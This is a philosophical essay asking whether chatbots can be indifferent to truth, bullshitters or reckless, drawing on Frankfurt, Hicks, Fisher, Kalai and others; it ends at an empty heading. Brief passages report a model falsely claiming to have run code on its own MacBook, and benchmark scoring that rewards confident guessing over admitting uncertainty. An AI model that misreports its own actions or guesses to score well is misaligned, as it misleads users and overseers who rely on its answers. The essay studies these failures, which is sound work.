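# Can Language Models Be Indifferent to Truth or Reckless?

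## What do indifference, recklessness and bullshit mean, and how does a language model come to say something?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are often right but sometimes false and worded confidently. Engineers call the plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Critics go further and say that a model does not care about truth, that it bullshits, or that it acts recklessly. Applied to people, these words describe a state of mind, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has one. Whether the words fit a model depends partly on what they require of anything they describe, and partly on how current models work.

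### One wrong birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

To call the chatbot's first answer, 3 July, an error is to say only that the date is wrong, like a misprint in a reference book. A birth certificate can settle that. To say that the chatbot didn't care whether the date was right is to make a claim about how it produced the answer. It could have been indifferent even if 3 July had happened to be correct. Nor does a wrong date prove indifference, since a careful biographer can copy one from a faulty register.

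Recklessness is consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence is failing to take the care one ought to take, and a person can be negligent without ever noticing the risk. (Legal tests of recklessness vary in how much awareness they require.) A wrong birthday endangers almost nobody, so "reckless" seems too strong a word for it. The word fits better in a case that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions, in which lawyers had to pay $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they believed to be real. But high stakes alone don't make an act reckless, because whoever or whatever took the risk must also have been aware of the danger. Recklessness doesn't require indifference to truth, either. A reporter may badly want her story to be right and still publish it before her second source has called back.

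Together, the three dates look like guesses, since at most one could be right and the prompt had given the model the option not to answer. But guessing doesn't necessarily mean indifference to truth, since a quiz contestant who guesses usually cares a great deal about being right.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Most philosophical work on not caring about truth goes back to Frankfurt (1988), *On bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986 and reissued as a book in 2005. Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar tries to lead his hearer away from what he believes is true, so he has to pay attention to the truth. The bullshitter chooses his statements for some other purpose, and his intention is "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". He hides this by presenting himself as someone trying to inform. His statements need not be false. Frankfurt compares them to counterfeits, because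 a counterfeit can be an exact copy and still be defective in how it was made.

Frankfurt's best-known example, which he introduces while discussing the politer word "humbug", is a Fourth of July orator who says the Founding Fathers had divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to change anyone's view of American history.

In another example, Ludwig Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal was miserable in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. She told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad. On Frankfurt's reading, she was "not even trying" to get things right, so she had not made a careless slip either.

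Frankfurt places the essence of bullshit in indifference to how things really are, but he also holds that the one indispensable mark of a bullshitter is that he misrepresents what he is up to. The orator does both, while Pascal, who was probably just trying to speak colourfully, seems to fit only the part about indifference. When Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt to ChatGPT in 2024, they accordingly distinguished hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is not. They claim in their abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs".

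The philosopher Andreas Stokke condensed Frankfurt's view into four conditions, which Fisher (2024) restates as follows.

| Condition | Mental state it mentions |
| --- | --- |
| The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false | Indifference, which in people is ordinarily an attitude |
| She is indifferent to what her audience believes | Indifference again, this time to other people's beliefs |
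| She intends to deceive her audience into thinking that she is not bullshitting | An intention |
| Bullshitting and lying are incompatible | None directly, though lying itself involves a belief |

Philosophers call beliefs and intentions propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim or a state of affairs. The intention to deceive is the most demanding of these, because it requires a view about what the audience will think and a plan to influence it. Indifference is harder to classify because it can mean either a stance someone takes or simply a lack of concern, and much of the argument about chatbots depends on which of these Frankfurt's account of bullshit requires.

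Frankfurt later gave up the claim that bullshitting and lying exclude each other. Stokke and Fallis (2025) recount in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* that he came to think advertisers choose their words without caring what is true, and sometimes also know that what they say is false. Advertisers who know this are bullshitting and lying at once. Stokke and Fallis add a similar case, in which the Fourth of July orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after researching it and concluding that it never happened.

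They also explore a sharper test of indifference. A speaker fails to be guided by the truth if she would make the same statement for the same reasons whether she believed it or disbelieved it. Louise tells Tom that it always rains in Chicago so that he will buy an umbrella. She fails to be guided by the truth, because the sale would be her reason either way. Jerry invents a dinner with his mother to escape an invitation, but if there had really been a dinner, he would have mentioned it because it was true. The test is more exact than the phrase "does not care", but it depends on what the speaker believes. Applying it to a chatbot therefore requires an account of what it would mean for the chatbot to believe or disbelieve that Kalai was born on 3 July.

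### Incoherent or merely false

Fisher observes that all these accounts assume bullshitters have minds, and that until recently nobody had reason to ask about a machine without one. She raises the worry that calling a language model a bullshitter is a category error. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but neither the wind nor the stones have said anything. On a standard view, saying something requires the right intentions. If language models have none, then on this view they don't say anything either, so it would be a mistake to describe one as not caring whether what it said was true.

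The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the idea of a category mistake in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagines a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the University is. The visitor's mistake is to put the University in the same category as the buildings, when it is the way they are all organised.

A description can therefore fail in two different ways. "This emerald is red" is false, but anyone who understands it knows what a red emerald would look like. "The number seven is green" fails because numbers are not the kind of thing that can have a colour. Philosophers still argue about whether such sentences are meaningless or just false in every possible case. Either way, it makes sense to call an attribution coherent only if its subject is the kind of thing it could be true or false of.

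Whether it is false or incoherent to call a language model "indifferent to truth" matters in practice. If it is incoherent, no experiment bears on the claim, and a better model will not change the verdict. If it is coherent, the claim may be true of one model and false of the next. Fisher worries that models cannot say things if they lack intentions. If today's models just happen to lack intentions, the richer attributions are false of them. To show that the attributions are incoherent, a critic would have to argue that a model is the wrong kind of thing to have intentions at all.

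### From training text to an answer

Developers build a language model from a neural network, which contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and a vast collection of text. In pre-training, the network receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually followed more probable. To produce text, the network repeats this prediction word by word. In Fisher's example, both "cat" and "postman" are likely after "The dog barks at the", and a randomising step chooses between them. Because of the same randomness, a model can give three different dates when asked the same question about someone's birthday.

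Fisher infers that, as far as anyone knows, language models assess only how probable one word is after others, not whether their output is true. This inference is hasty, because what a trained network does can differ from what its training rewarded. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding multi-digit multiplication. Kalai and colleagues note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, so word-by-word output shows little by itself.

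Birthdays are a different matter from multiplication, because no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prove that pre-training leads to errors on facts of this kind even when the training text contains none. They turn the network into a judge: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

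error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, which the authors argue is also small after pre-training. So a network that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will also produce wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the network to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The theorem explains these errors without referring to any attitude toward truth, though it doesn't rule one out.

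After pre-training, a network can continue documents, but it needs post-training to become reliably useful as an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training adjusts the weights towards answers that people, or a second model of their preferences, rate highly. Ratings reflect truth only as far as the raters can tell what is true. Kalai and colleagues report that RLHF and related methods do reduce hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories. They attribute the confident guessing that remains to the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would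 raise the expected score only when the guess had a better than even chance of being right.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and developers train this largely by rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct solution. A model can use this reasoning to check its answer, but the answer it gives may not follow the check. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, began its reply by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions.

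Tools bring in information from outside the network. With web search, the network outputs a query, ordinary software runs it, and the results are added to the text from which the network continues. An answer about a birthday then depends on a web page as well as on the weights. Kalai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a wrong title without searching the web. A model's statement that it used a tool is also generated text, so the model can produce it without having used the tool. For example, OpenAI's o3 has sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook.

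### What "it" refers to

The "it" in "it did not care" can mean the network, a character or a product. The network is the trained set of weights, which can continue a pirate story or a tax form as easily as a chat. The character is the Assistant, whose lines the network generates when the text is a conversation with a user. The product is what a company offers, such as ChatGPT, and includes the hidden instructions, search tools and filters around the network.

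Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, base their theory on the difference between a network and a character. They argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, much as a novelist does, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the version for general readers, says that the user is in an important sense talking to a character in an AI-generated story rather than to the AI itself. Developers now shape that character deliberately. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) defines character training as post-training that puts traits, values and manner into the weights, and says the public literature has largely not explored it.

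Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues suggest that the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have been using the number for something else, such as a coded message. Similarly, if the network had no better date to supply than 3 July, the Assistant may still be written as a conscientious helper who sincerely believes that date. It would then be false to say that the character did not care, but whether the network cared would remain an open question.

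Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, the character that the network simulates, but risky to ascribe them to the network itself. Ascribing them to the character helps with prediction, but the Assistant's concern for truth might be no more real than Iago's malice, which a theatregoer can truly describe even if nobody in the theatre is malicious. They also leave open whether the character accounts for everything the system does. On one view, the network is like an operating system that only runs the simulation, and the character is like a person inside it. On another, the network has aims of its own and wears the character as a mask.

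People who call a chatbot reckless often mean the product and the people who decided to release it. A product can also change while keeping its name. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and received a detailed account of the splash, the photographers and his good-natured smile. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its outputs for truth. A user can't tell from the two replies whether OpenAI had retrained the network, rewritten the Assistant's instructions or added a filter around both.

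## Is having no attitude to truth the same as being indifferent to it?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has a mind. If they are right, we can call it a bullshitter without looking inside the network or finding out what OpenAI changed.

### The argument by cases

Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. In *Output first*, the slides of a talk on the debate, Wyatt describes this as a genus with two species: hard bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit, in which he does not. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator produces hard bullshit, while Fania Pascal produces soft bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think many advertisers produce soft bullshit too. Cigarette advertisers who portray smokers as being as brave as cowboys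 hardly conceal their purpose, since everybody expects them to say such things.

Their reasons for allowing that bullshit can occur without deception come from Frankfurt. Most of his descriptions mention only what the bullshitter fails to do, for example that he "pays no attention" to the truth. Frankfurt also warned that bullshit weakens people's respect for the difference between true and false, and someone who talks for the sake of talking can do that damage without hiding anything.

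With these definitions, the argument runs as follows.

1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce convincing, humanlike text. So it still does not intend to convey truths.
4. Either way, then, ChatGPT does not intend to convey truths.
5. Anything that produces utterances without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
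6. So what ChatGPT produces is bullshit, and at least soft bullshit.

The conclusion applies to correct answers as well as wrong ones. The same three authors write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". They accept that a likely continuation of a text will often be true, but reply that good human bullshit also contains a fair amount of truth. The phrase "at least soft" is slightly loose because, by their definitions, nothing can be both soft and hard bullshit. If ChatGPT intends to pass itself off as a person, as they think it may, its bullshit is hard rather than soft.

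Step 3 is partly a factual claim about design, so evidence about how developers train chatbots could count against it. The case where ChatGPT has no intentions looks much safer, because if it intends nothing, it trivially doesn't intend to convey truths, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Step 5, which the authors leave unstated, is false as it stands. A liar doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet he isn't indifferent to them. To be indifferent, a speaker must at least have no intention to convey the truth or to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater seem to have this stricter condition in mind when they say that ChatGPT presumably can't care about conveying or hiding the truth, since it can't care about anything. A chatbot with no intentions at all meets the stricter condition too.

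The remaining step in the argument is from having no intentions to being indifferent. A speaker in *Hard vs Soft 1*, a recorded explanation of the authors' view, treats this step as true by definition, saying the models are soft bullshitters because "they cannot care about the truth". An article in The Conversation argues that calling ChatGPT a bullshitter doesn't go far enough, because it has "no regard for anything". But if having no regard for anything is enough for indifference to truth, then ChatGPT is just as indifferent to falsehood, to spelling and to whether its text convinces anybody, which is a strange result for the argument. Frankfurt's orator, by contrast, cares so much about what the crowd thinks of him that we notice his indifference to history.

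### Rocks and railway announcements

Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock can't care about anything either, and that it would be "patently absurd" to conclude that rocks are bullshitters. A book is closer to a language model because it can contain bullshit, but it still isn't a bullshitter.

They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, itself produces text. It also appears to perform speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as asserting or promising) independently of its users and designers. Its sentences are typically meaningful, and its design helps bullshit succeed in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not.

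This may be enough to exclude rocks, but it does so by adding a condition that leaves them as indifferent to truth as before. ChatGPT differs from a rock in producing sentences that people can take for statements. "Soft bullshitter" then means roughly "producer of speech-like text that has no concern for truth", and the last part of that description applies to a rock as much as to ChatGPT.

The added condition is also too broad. At many railway stations, a computer assembles recorded words into announcements such as "The 9.14 to Leeds is running eight minutes late." The sentences are meaningful and travellers take them for statements, but the computer has no intentions. If speech-like text produced without concern for truth were always bullshit, every one of these announcements would be bullshit, including the accurate ones.

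Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that engineers built the announcement system to report when trains run, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT to sound convincing. This reply seems right, but it changes the argument. Both machines lack intentions, so the explanation of why only ChatGPT bullshits now lies in what their makers built them for. The case without intentions is therefore no longer trivial, because it depends on the same claim about design as step 3. If a company succeeded in building a chatbot to give true answers, that chatbot would be a counterexample.

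Equating indifference with having no attitudes is also odd because having no attitudes doesn't come in degrees. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* argues that applying Frankfurt's concept to systems that aren't agents is a category error, but it also describes giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek the same prompts to see which behaved more like a bullshitter. For example, when asked what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to point out that Caesar was a Roman, while DeepSeek tended to carry on as though the conquest had taken place. The trials were informal, with no published scores, and both products have changed since. Still, somebody who saw such a difference might naturally say that one chatbot was more indifferent to truth than the other. If indifference is just the absence of attitudes, and neither system has any, that comparison makes no sense.

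### Not caring, and being blind

"ChatGPT does not care about truth" can be a plain denial that ChatGPT cares, which would be equally true of a rock or the number seven. "ChatGPT is indifferent to truth" can also mean only that the system has no concern for truth. This is the absence reading of the phrase. In people, though, indifference is normally an attitude towards something. A juror who is indifferent to the verdict can consider acquittal and conviction, and neither matters to her. On this attitude reading, only something that can take a stance towards truth can be indifferent to it.

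Logicians have names for the difference. A statement and its plain denial are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. Contraries can't both be true, but they can both be false. "This water is boiling" and "this water is freezing" are contraries, since the water may be lukewarm. Write C(x) for "x cares about truth" and I(x) for "x takes the stance of not caring about truth". Then

I(x) implies not-C(x), but not-C(x) does not imply I(x).

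The argument by cases shows that a chatbot without intentions doesn't care about truth. But if indifference is an attitude, the argument must show that the chatbot has that attitude. Inferring this from the chatbot's lack of concern is no better than inferring that water is freezing because it isn't boiling.

Blindness suggests a position in between. Aristotle, in *The Categories*, observes that we don't call everything without sight blind, or everything without teeth toothless. We use these words only of what lacks sight or teeth "at the time when by nature it should" have them. A stone is not blind, and neither is a newborn kitten whose eyes have yet to open. Lacks of this kind are called privations. Aristotle also notes that only an affirmation and its denial must divide into one truth and one falsehood, which is why a stone can be neither sighted nor blind. (He distinguishes privation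 from what he calls contrariety, but "sighted" and "blind" are contraries in the modern sense.)

| Reading of "x is indifferent to truth" | What it requires | True of a rock? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | x has no concern for truth | Yes |
| Privation | x has no concern for truth and is the kind of thing that should have it | No |
| Attitude | x can take a stance towards truth and takes the stance of not caring | No |

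In English, "indifferent" can describe something that has no attitudes at all, as when poets call the stars or the sea indifferent. This doesn't show that Frankfurt's account of bullshit uses the word in that sense, since nobody accuses the sea of bullshitting.

If a company builds a chatbot to inform people, and nothing in it responds to whether its answers are true, its condition is a little like blindness. A chatbot has no nature in the way a kitten does, but it has a purpose, and people readily treat an artefact as deprived of something if its purpose requires it. A clock without hands, unlike a pebble, is missing something. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can't easily say that ChatGPT is deprived in this way, because they hold that OpenAI designed it to be convincing rather than accurate, in which case it lacks nothing that its makers meant it to have.

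Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, lists some looser senses of privation that might suit them better. He says people even speak of a plant as "deprived" of eyes. He also distinguishes a blind man, who lacks the sight that is normal for him, from a mole, which lacks the sight that is normal for the wider kind it belongs to. ChatGPT might be like the mole, because most of those who answer questions care at least a little whether their answers are right, and ChatGPT would be an exception. But this requires ChatGPT to belong to that group, and Fisher gives a reason to doubt that it does.

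### Does a chatbot say anything?

Fisher notes that one could insist that indifference is a positive attitude, but she grants for the sake of argument that having no attitude to truth is enough. Her objection is that bullshit was defined as an utterance whose *speaker* is indifferent to its truth. On the standard view, which she traces to the philosopher Paul Grice, saying something requires the right intentions. Supposing that ChatGPT has no intentions makes its lack of concern for truth easy to show, but it also means that ChatGPT is not a speaker and so does not fit the definition. Fisher adds that the same objection applies to rival accounts of bullshitting, since they are also about speakers who say things.

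Apologies raise a similar problem. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that apologising is a speech act that requires an agent with certain capacities, so a chatbot can offer only a rote apology. Apologies fail at much of their purpose when nobody is sorry. But a sentence can still inform a user when nobody has asserted it. Someone who reads "The capital of France is Paris" can still learn what the capital is.

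The best reply to Fisher starts from this difference and draws mostly on points she makes herself. In one ordinary sense, what is said depends more on the conventions of a language than on anyone's intentions. ChatGPT's sentence about Paris has its usual English meaning and answers a question. Developers built the system to produce such answers, so the sentence isn't an accident, unlike a word that stones on a beach happen to spell. Fisher accepts enough of this to build her own definition of bullshitting, under which a system bullshits if it answers factual questions without first assessing its answers for truth.

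She doesn't think this helps Hicks, Humphries and Slater's position as it stands, because they are describing an activity, which requires a speaker as well as sentences. They could respond by weakening their definition of the activity too, so that "speaking" means producing sentences that serve as answers and "indifferent" means having no concern for truth. This position is consistent, but it again applies to the railway computer as well as ChatGPT, unless somebody adds a condition about design.

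Another reply treats the conversation as a fiction. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention the proposal that people can usefully talk as if a chatbot's outputs expressed claims, even if strictly they have no meaning. They also concede in Scientific American that treating ChatGPT as a partner in conversation may be "a bit of a pretense". But if the speaker exists only within a pretence, we have to look at how that speaker is portrayed. Developers often write the Assistant, the character whose lines the network generates, as careful and sincere, so within the fiction the speaker does care about truth. A critic who calls this speaker indifferent because the network lacks concern for truth is confusing a description of the character with a description of the machinery.

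### Could it have cared?

According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) object that a human soft bullshitter, though unconcerned about the truth of certain assertions, is still capable of such concern. Pascal gave no thought to what run-over dogs feel, but she could have, and no doubt she cared whether other things she said were right. Whether a language model is capable of any such concern is highly contentious. Gunkel and Coghlan conclude that Hicks, Humphries and Slater anthropomorphise the models, and they would rather look for bullshit in the outputs.

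The premise that models cannot care can lead to opposite conclusions. *Hard vs Soft 1* concludes that models must be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, concludes that ChatGPT can't be indifferent, just as a mathematical function can't be indifferent to its output. The post contains both "It doesn't care, because it cannot care" and "Attributing indifference to a non-agent is a category mistake". These statements are compatible if the first only denies that ChatGPT cares and the second uses the attitude reading of indifference. The absence reading can therefore be true of ChatGPT even if the attitude reading is a category mistake, and people who disagree about whether it is indifferent may only be using the word differently.

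Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the word "bullshit" even as a metaphor. They hold that we shouldn't look to the human mind for comparisons if we want to understand a chatbot's factual mistakes. A missing capacity doesn't by itself rule out a metaphor, since we call alleys "blind" even though they never had eyes. Pantsar and Fabry object that this metaphor doesn't help anyone understand chatbots, which is a separate question from whether it could be literally true.

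Defenders of Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply to Gunkel and Coghlan that an individual can be indifferent to something without being capable of concern for it. We would still call a man indifferent to other people's pain if he had been unable from birth to feel any concern for it, just as we call a man blind if he has never been able to see. On this reply, indifference depends on whether the individual belongs to a kind whose members normally have the concern.

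The reply works for people, but it is harder to extend to chatbots. The man is a human being whatever we compare him with. A chatbot can be grouped with librarians, who normally care whether they are right, or with railway announcement systems, which don't, and whether it counts as indifferent seems to depend on the grouping. Still, Gunkel and Coghlan's objection is weaker than the charge of a category mistake. Calling a capacity contentious doesn't rule out that the model has it, and Wyatt allows that as models advance it may become desirable to anthropomorphise them to a significant degree. If some later model could acquire the capacity, then calling a model indifferent in the richer sense makes sense today, even if it is false of every model so far.

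### Actors, singers and the missing motive

Routledge believes that none of these replies fully meets the argument on its own terms, and he includes Fisher's and Gunkel and Coghlan's among those that don't in the abstract of *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025). His own objection, which he explains for a general audience in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), is that indifference to truth is not enough for bullshit. Someone rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true, but they aren't bullshitting, because they lack the ulterior motive that a bullshitter pursues without regard for truth.

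Routledge thinks the motive gives the concept its moral force, and that the concept fails without it. He thinks chatbots have no motives that threaten truth. He grants that they have cultural biases and can reflect their owners' politics, but points out that bias need not involve indifference. A partisan historian may care passionately about getting the facts right. He also thinks it misleading to call a chatbot indifferent to truth, since it can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps us find geographic north by tracking the Earth's magnetic field.

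Frankfurt's text gives him some support. In a passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter's speech is not "anarchically impulsive" but guided by a motive that is unconcerned with how things are. Even Pascal, who wasn't deceiving anyone, was presumably trying to be vivid. If the motive is what has to be unconcerned with truth, then a system without any motive can't satisfy the description, though it seemed to satisfy it trivially.

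The examples of the actor and the singer are less decisive, since neither asserts anything. Wyatt suggests that by "utterance" Hicks, Humphries and Slater presumably mean an assertion. Someone who asks a question is indifferent to its truth-value, because it doesn't have one, but the three authors wouldn't call the question bullshit just because of that. Similarly, when friends in a bull session try out opinions on religion or relationships to hear how they sound, Frankfurt doesn't count this as bullshit, because nobody pretends to be committed to what they say. We can exclude actors and singers on the same ground without mentioning their motives.

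But this reply makes Fisher's objection harder to avoid. If "utterance" covers any string of meaningful words, the actor is a bullshitter, but if it covers only assertions, a chatbot without intentions may never have made one. Fisher suggests avoiding both problems by looking at the request. A chatbot's output can count as true or false when it answers a fact-seeking prompt, such as a question about somebody's birthday, but not when the user asks for a story. This distinguishes the chatbot from the singer without assuming that the chatbot has a mind. It doesn't supply a motive, though, so it doesn't affect Routledge's main claim.

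Hicks, Humphries and Slater also call ChatGPT a bullshit machine, whose user is the bullshitter, so they can find a motive in the user. In their example, a student who hands in a generated essay doesn't care whether it is true and wants the marker to think that an interested and attentive person wrote it. He would care if he asked for an essay on the philosophy of science and got a recipe for Bakewell tarts, but his concern would be with whether it looked right. They think that ChatGPT contributes more than a pen would, since a pen creates nothing without its user's direction. Even so, the motive in this example belongs to the student, and so does the clearest case of indifference. The example gives us no reason to say that the same chatbot is bullshitting when a nurse asks it about a dose because she wants to get the dose right.

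## What do these words still say on a deflationary or pleonastic reading?

When people call a chatbot indifferent to truth, they may be using "indifferent" as a short way of describing its answers, without attributing a state of mind to it. On this deflationary reading, a mental word commits the speaker to less than it seems to.

Some philosophers use "deflationism" to mean the denial that language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises arguments for that denial, but partly by deflating words in the sense used here. It argues that ordinary practice gives us some reason, which further evidence could defeat, to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided we understand those states in undemanding terms. It recommends more caution about consciousness. So deflating a word can be a way of applying it to a model. How much of the meaning of "indifferent",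 "bullshit" and "reckless" then remains depends on how far we deflate them.

### Something from nothing

The thinnest reading comes from Stephen Schiffer's *The Things We Mean* (2003). We can go from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido has the property of being a dog", and then to "there is a property that Fido has". The last sentence seems to mention something new, but we can reach it without learning anything more about Fido. Schiffer calls such steps something-from-nothing transformations and the things they introduce pleonastic entities.

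Schiffer thinks that properties exist. He calls them pleonastic because their existence implies nothing new about anything else. A pleonasm is ordinarily a needless word, like "free" in "free gift", but Hofweber (2006) warns in *Schiffer's New Theory of Propositions* that Schiffer does not mean that these entities are redundant.

Schiffer states this condition as a test. Let T be what we accepted before we began to talk about properties, limited to things that are not properties. Let N be the rule that introduces properties, and let s be any sentence in T's vocabulary. The addition is harmless if, for every such s,

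if T and N together entail s, then T alone entails s.

Logicians call an addition of this kind a conservative extension. Adding wishdates, defined as people whose existence is guaranteed whenever somebody wishes for a date, would not be conservative. Sainsbury (2005), in *Pleonastic Explanations*, points out that if we could infer wishdates from wishes, we would have to revise the population statistics. Properties cause no such trouble, since on Schiffer's view they are "mere shadows of predicates".

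The test is easy to pass, though. Pagin, reviewing *The Things We Mean*, defines a quee as something that is present wherever there has been a bee. Quees pass because they add nothing to what we could already infer about bees, but we can do without them. Pagin also notes that the rule for properties leads to a paradox. The property of being a dog is not itself a dog, so it seems to have the property of not applying to itself. If that second property applies to itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Schiffer keeps the rule and accepts that he cannot remove the paradox.

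### "Indifferent" as a rewording

Nobody seems to have applied Schiffer's idea to language models in print, though confirming this would take a thorough search. The analysis below follows his approach, but neither he nor anyone in the debate about chatbots is known to hold the position it describes.

Suppose that truth does not govern ChatGPT's statements, in the sense that it would give the same answers if the facts were different. (We would have to measure whether this is true of current models.) Then we can reason as follows.

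1. Truth does not govern ChatGPT's statements.
2. So ChatGPT has the property of making statements that truth does not govern.
3. Let "indifference to truth" be a name for that property.
4. So ChatGPT is indifferent to truth.

We took step 2 earlier with Fido. Step 3 is a decision about how to use a phrase, and we need it because 4 does not follow from 1 on the ordinary meaning of "indifferent". For example, a conscientious clerk might look up birthdays in a register that a prankster has filled with random dates. He would give the same answers whatever the real dates were, but he still cares about getting them right.

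To apply Schiffer's test, we add sentence 4 to everything we already knew about ChatGPT's answers, training and design, and check whether anything new follows about those matters. Nothing does if "indifferent" has only the meaning that step 3 gives it. A hospital manager who hears that a chatbot is indifferent to truth can't conclude that it will ignore a pharmacist's corrections, unless that already followed from the facts we started with. If he infers it from the word, he is using the word for an attitude, and his inference is like concluding that someone has a date because they wished for one.

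The pleonastic reading avoids some of the trouble with the absence reading, on which rocks and railway computers are as indifferent to truth as ChatGPT. On the pleonastic reading, a rock doesn't count as indifferent because it makes no statements, even in a loose sense. A railway computer doesn't either, because its announcements depend on whether the train is late. If somebody cut its connection to the signals and it kept announcing delays at random, it would be indifferent in this sense, though most people would call it broken rather than indifferent. This reading also allows for degrees, so if DeepSeek's answers about Rome and Julius Caesar depended less on the facts than ChatGPT's did, DeepSeek was more indifferent.

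The noun "indifference" can still mislead. Hofweber thinks that something-from-nothing transformations only rearrange words, and he challenges Schiffer with this example: the Fountain of Youth does not exist, so it is a non-existent object, so there is something that is a non-existent object. "ChatGPT's indifference" can likewise be a noun phrase formed from a lack, and it may lead a researcher to look for the indifference inside the network. She might well find out why the answers don't depend on the facts, but there need be no further fact about which pattern of weights *is* the indifference. According to Sainsbury, Schiffer similarly holds that if being in pain is such a thin property, there is no definite answer to whether it is the same property as being in a certain neural state.

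### The price of a free word

Thomas Nagel made a similar point about desires in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he argued against the view that a consideration can move someone to act only with the help of a desire he already has. Suppose a man books a dental appointment because it will spare him pain next year. Nagel allows that the man therefore wants to avoid that pain, since anyone who intentionally pursues a goal counts as wanting it. But we ascribe this desire merely because the prospect of pain moved him. That gives us no reason to think the desire helped to move him, and whatever explains why he booked the appointment will explain the desire too. Hunger, by contrast, is a desire that someone doesn't have for a reason, and it can explain why he went to the kitchen.

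On the pleonastic reading, ChatGPT's indifference is like the dental patient's desire. To say that truth does not govern ChatGPT's statements *because* ChatGPT is indifferent to truth is to offer the fact as its own explanation. A real explanation has to come from elsewhere, for example from Kalai and colleagues' account of how tests reward guessing. Sentence 1 helps a little to explain a single error, such as a wrong birthday, because if a chatbot's answers generally don't depend on the facts, the error is less likely to be a one-off slip. Sentence 4 adds nothing to that explanation.

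The parallel with Nagel is limited because his patient acts for a reason, whereas nothing in the four steps shows that ChatGPT pursues anything. A trivial ascription also doesn't rule out a richer state. The patient may have a dread of toothache that caused him to phone, and a chatbot that is indifferent in the pleonastic sense may also have an attitude.

The pleonastic reading also cannot support blame, because it only gives a new name to one of the facts we began with. If those facts do not make ChatGPT blameworthy, calling it "indifferent" does not either. The facts may show that a company was at fault for selling the system as a source of medical advice, but the word "indifferent" is not needed to show this. People despise a bullshitter partly because he could have bothered to find out the truth and did not, which is more than the pleonastic reading claims.

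This kind of reading works less well for recklessness than for indifference. Recklessness differs from negligence because it requires awareness of the risk. We could coin a name for the property of recommending dangerous doses that nothing has checked, but calling it "recklessness" would erase that distinction and make a gas heater with a faulty thermostat reckless too. Hard bullshit raises the same problem because it requires an intention to mislead, which we can't establish by rewording facts about outputs.

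### A missing check

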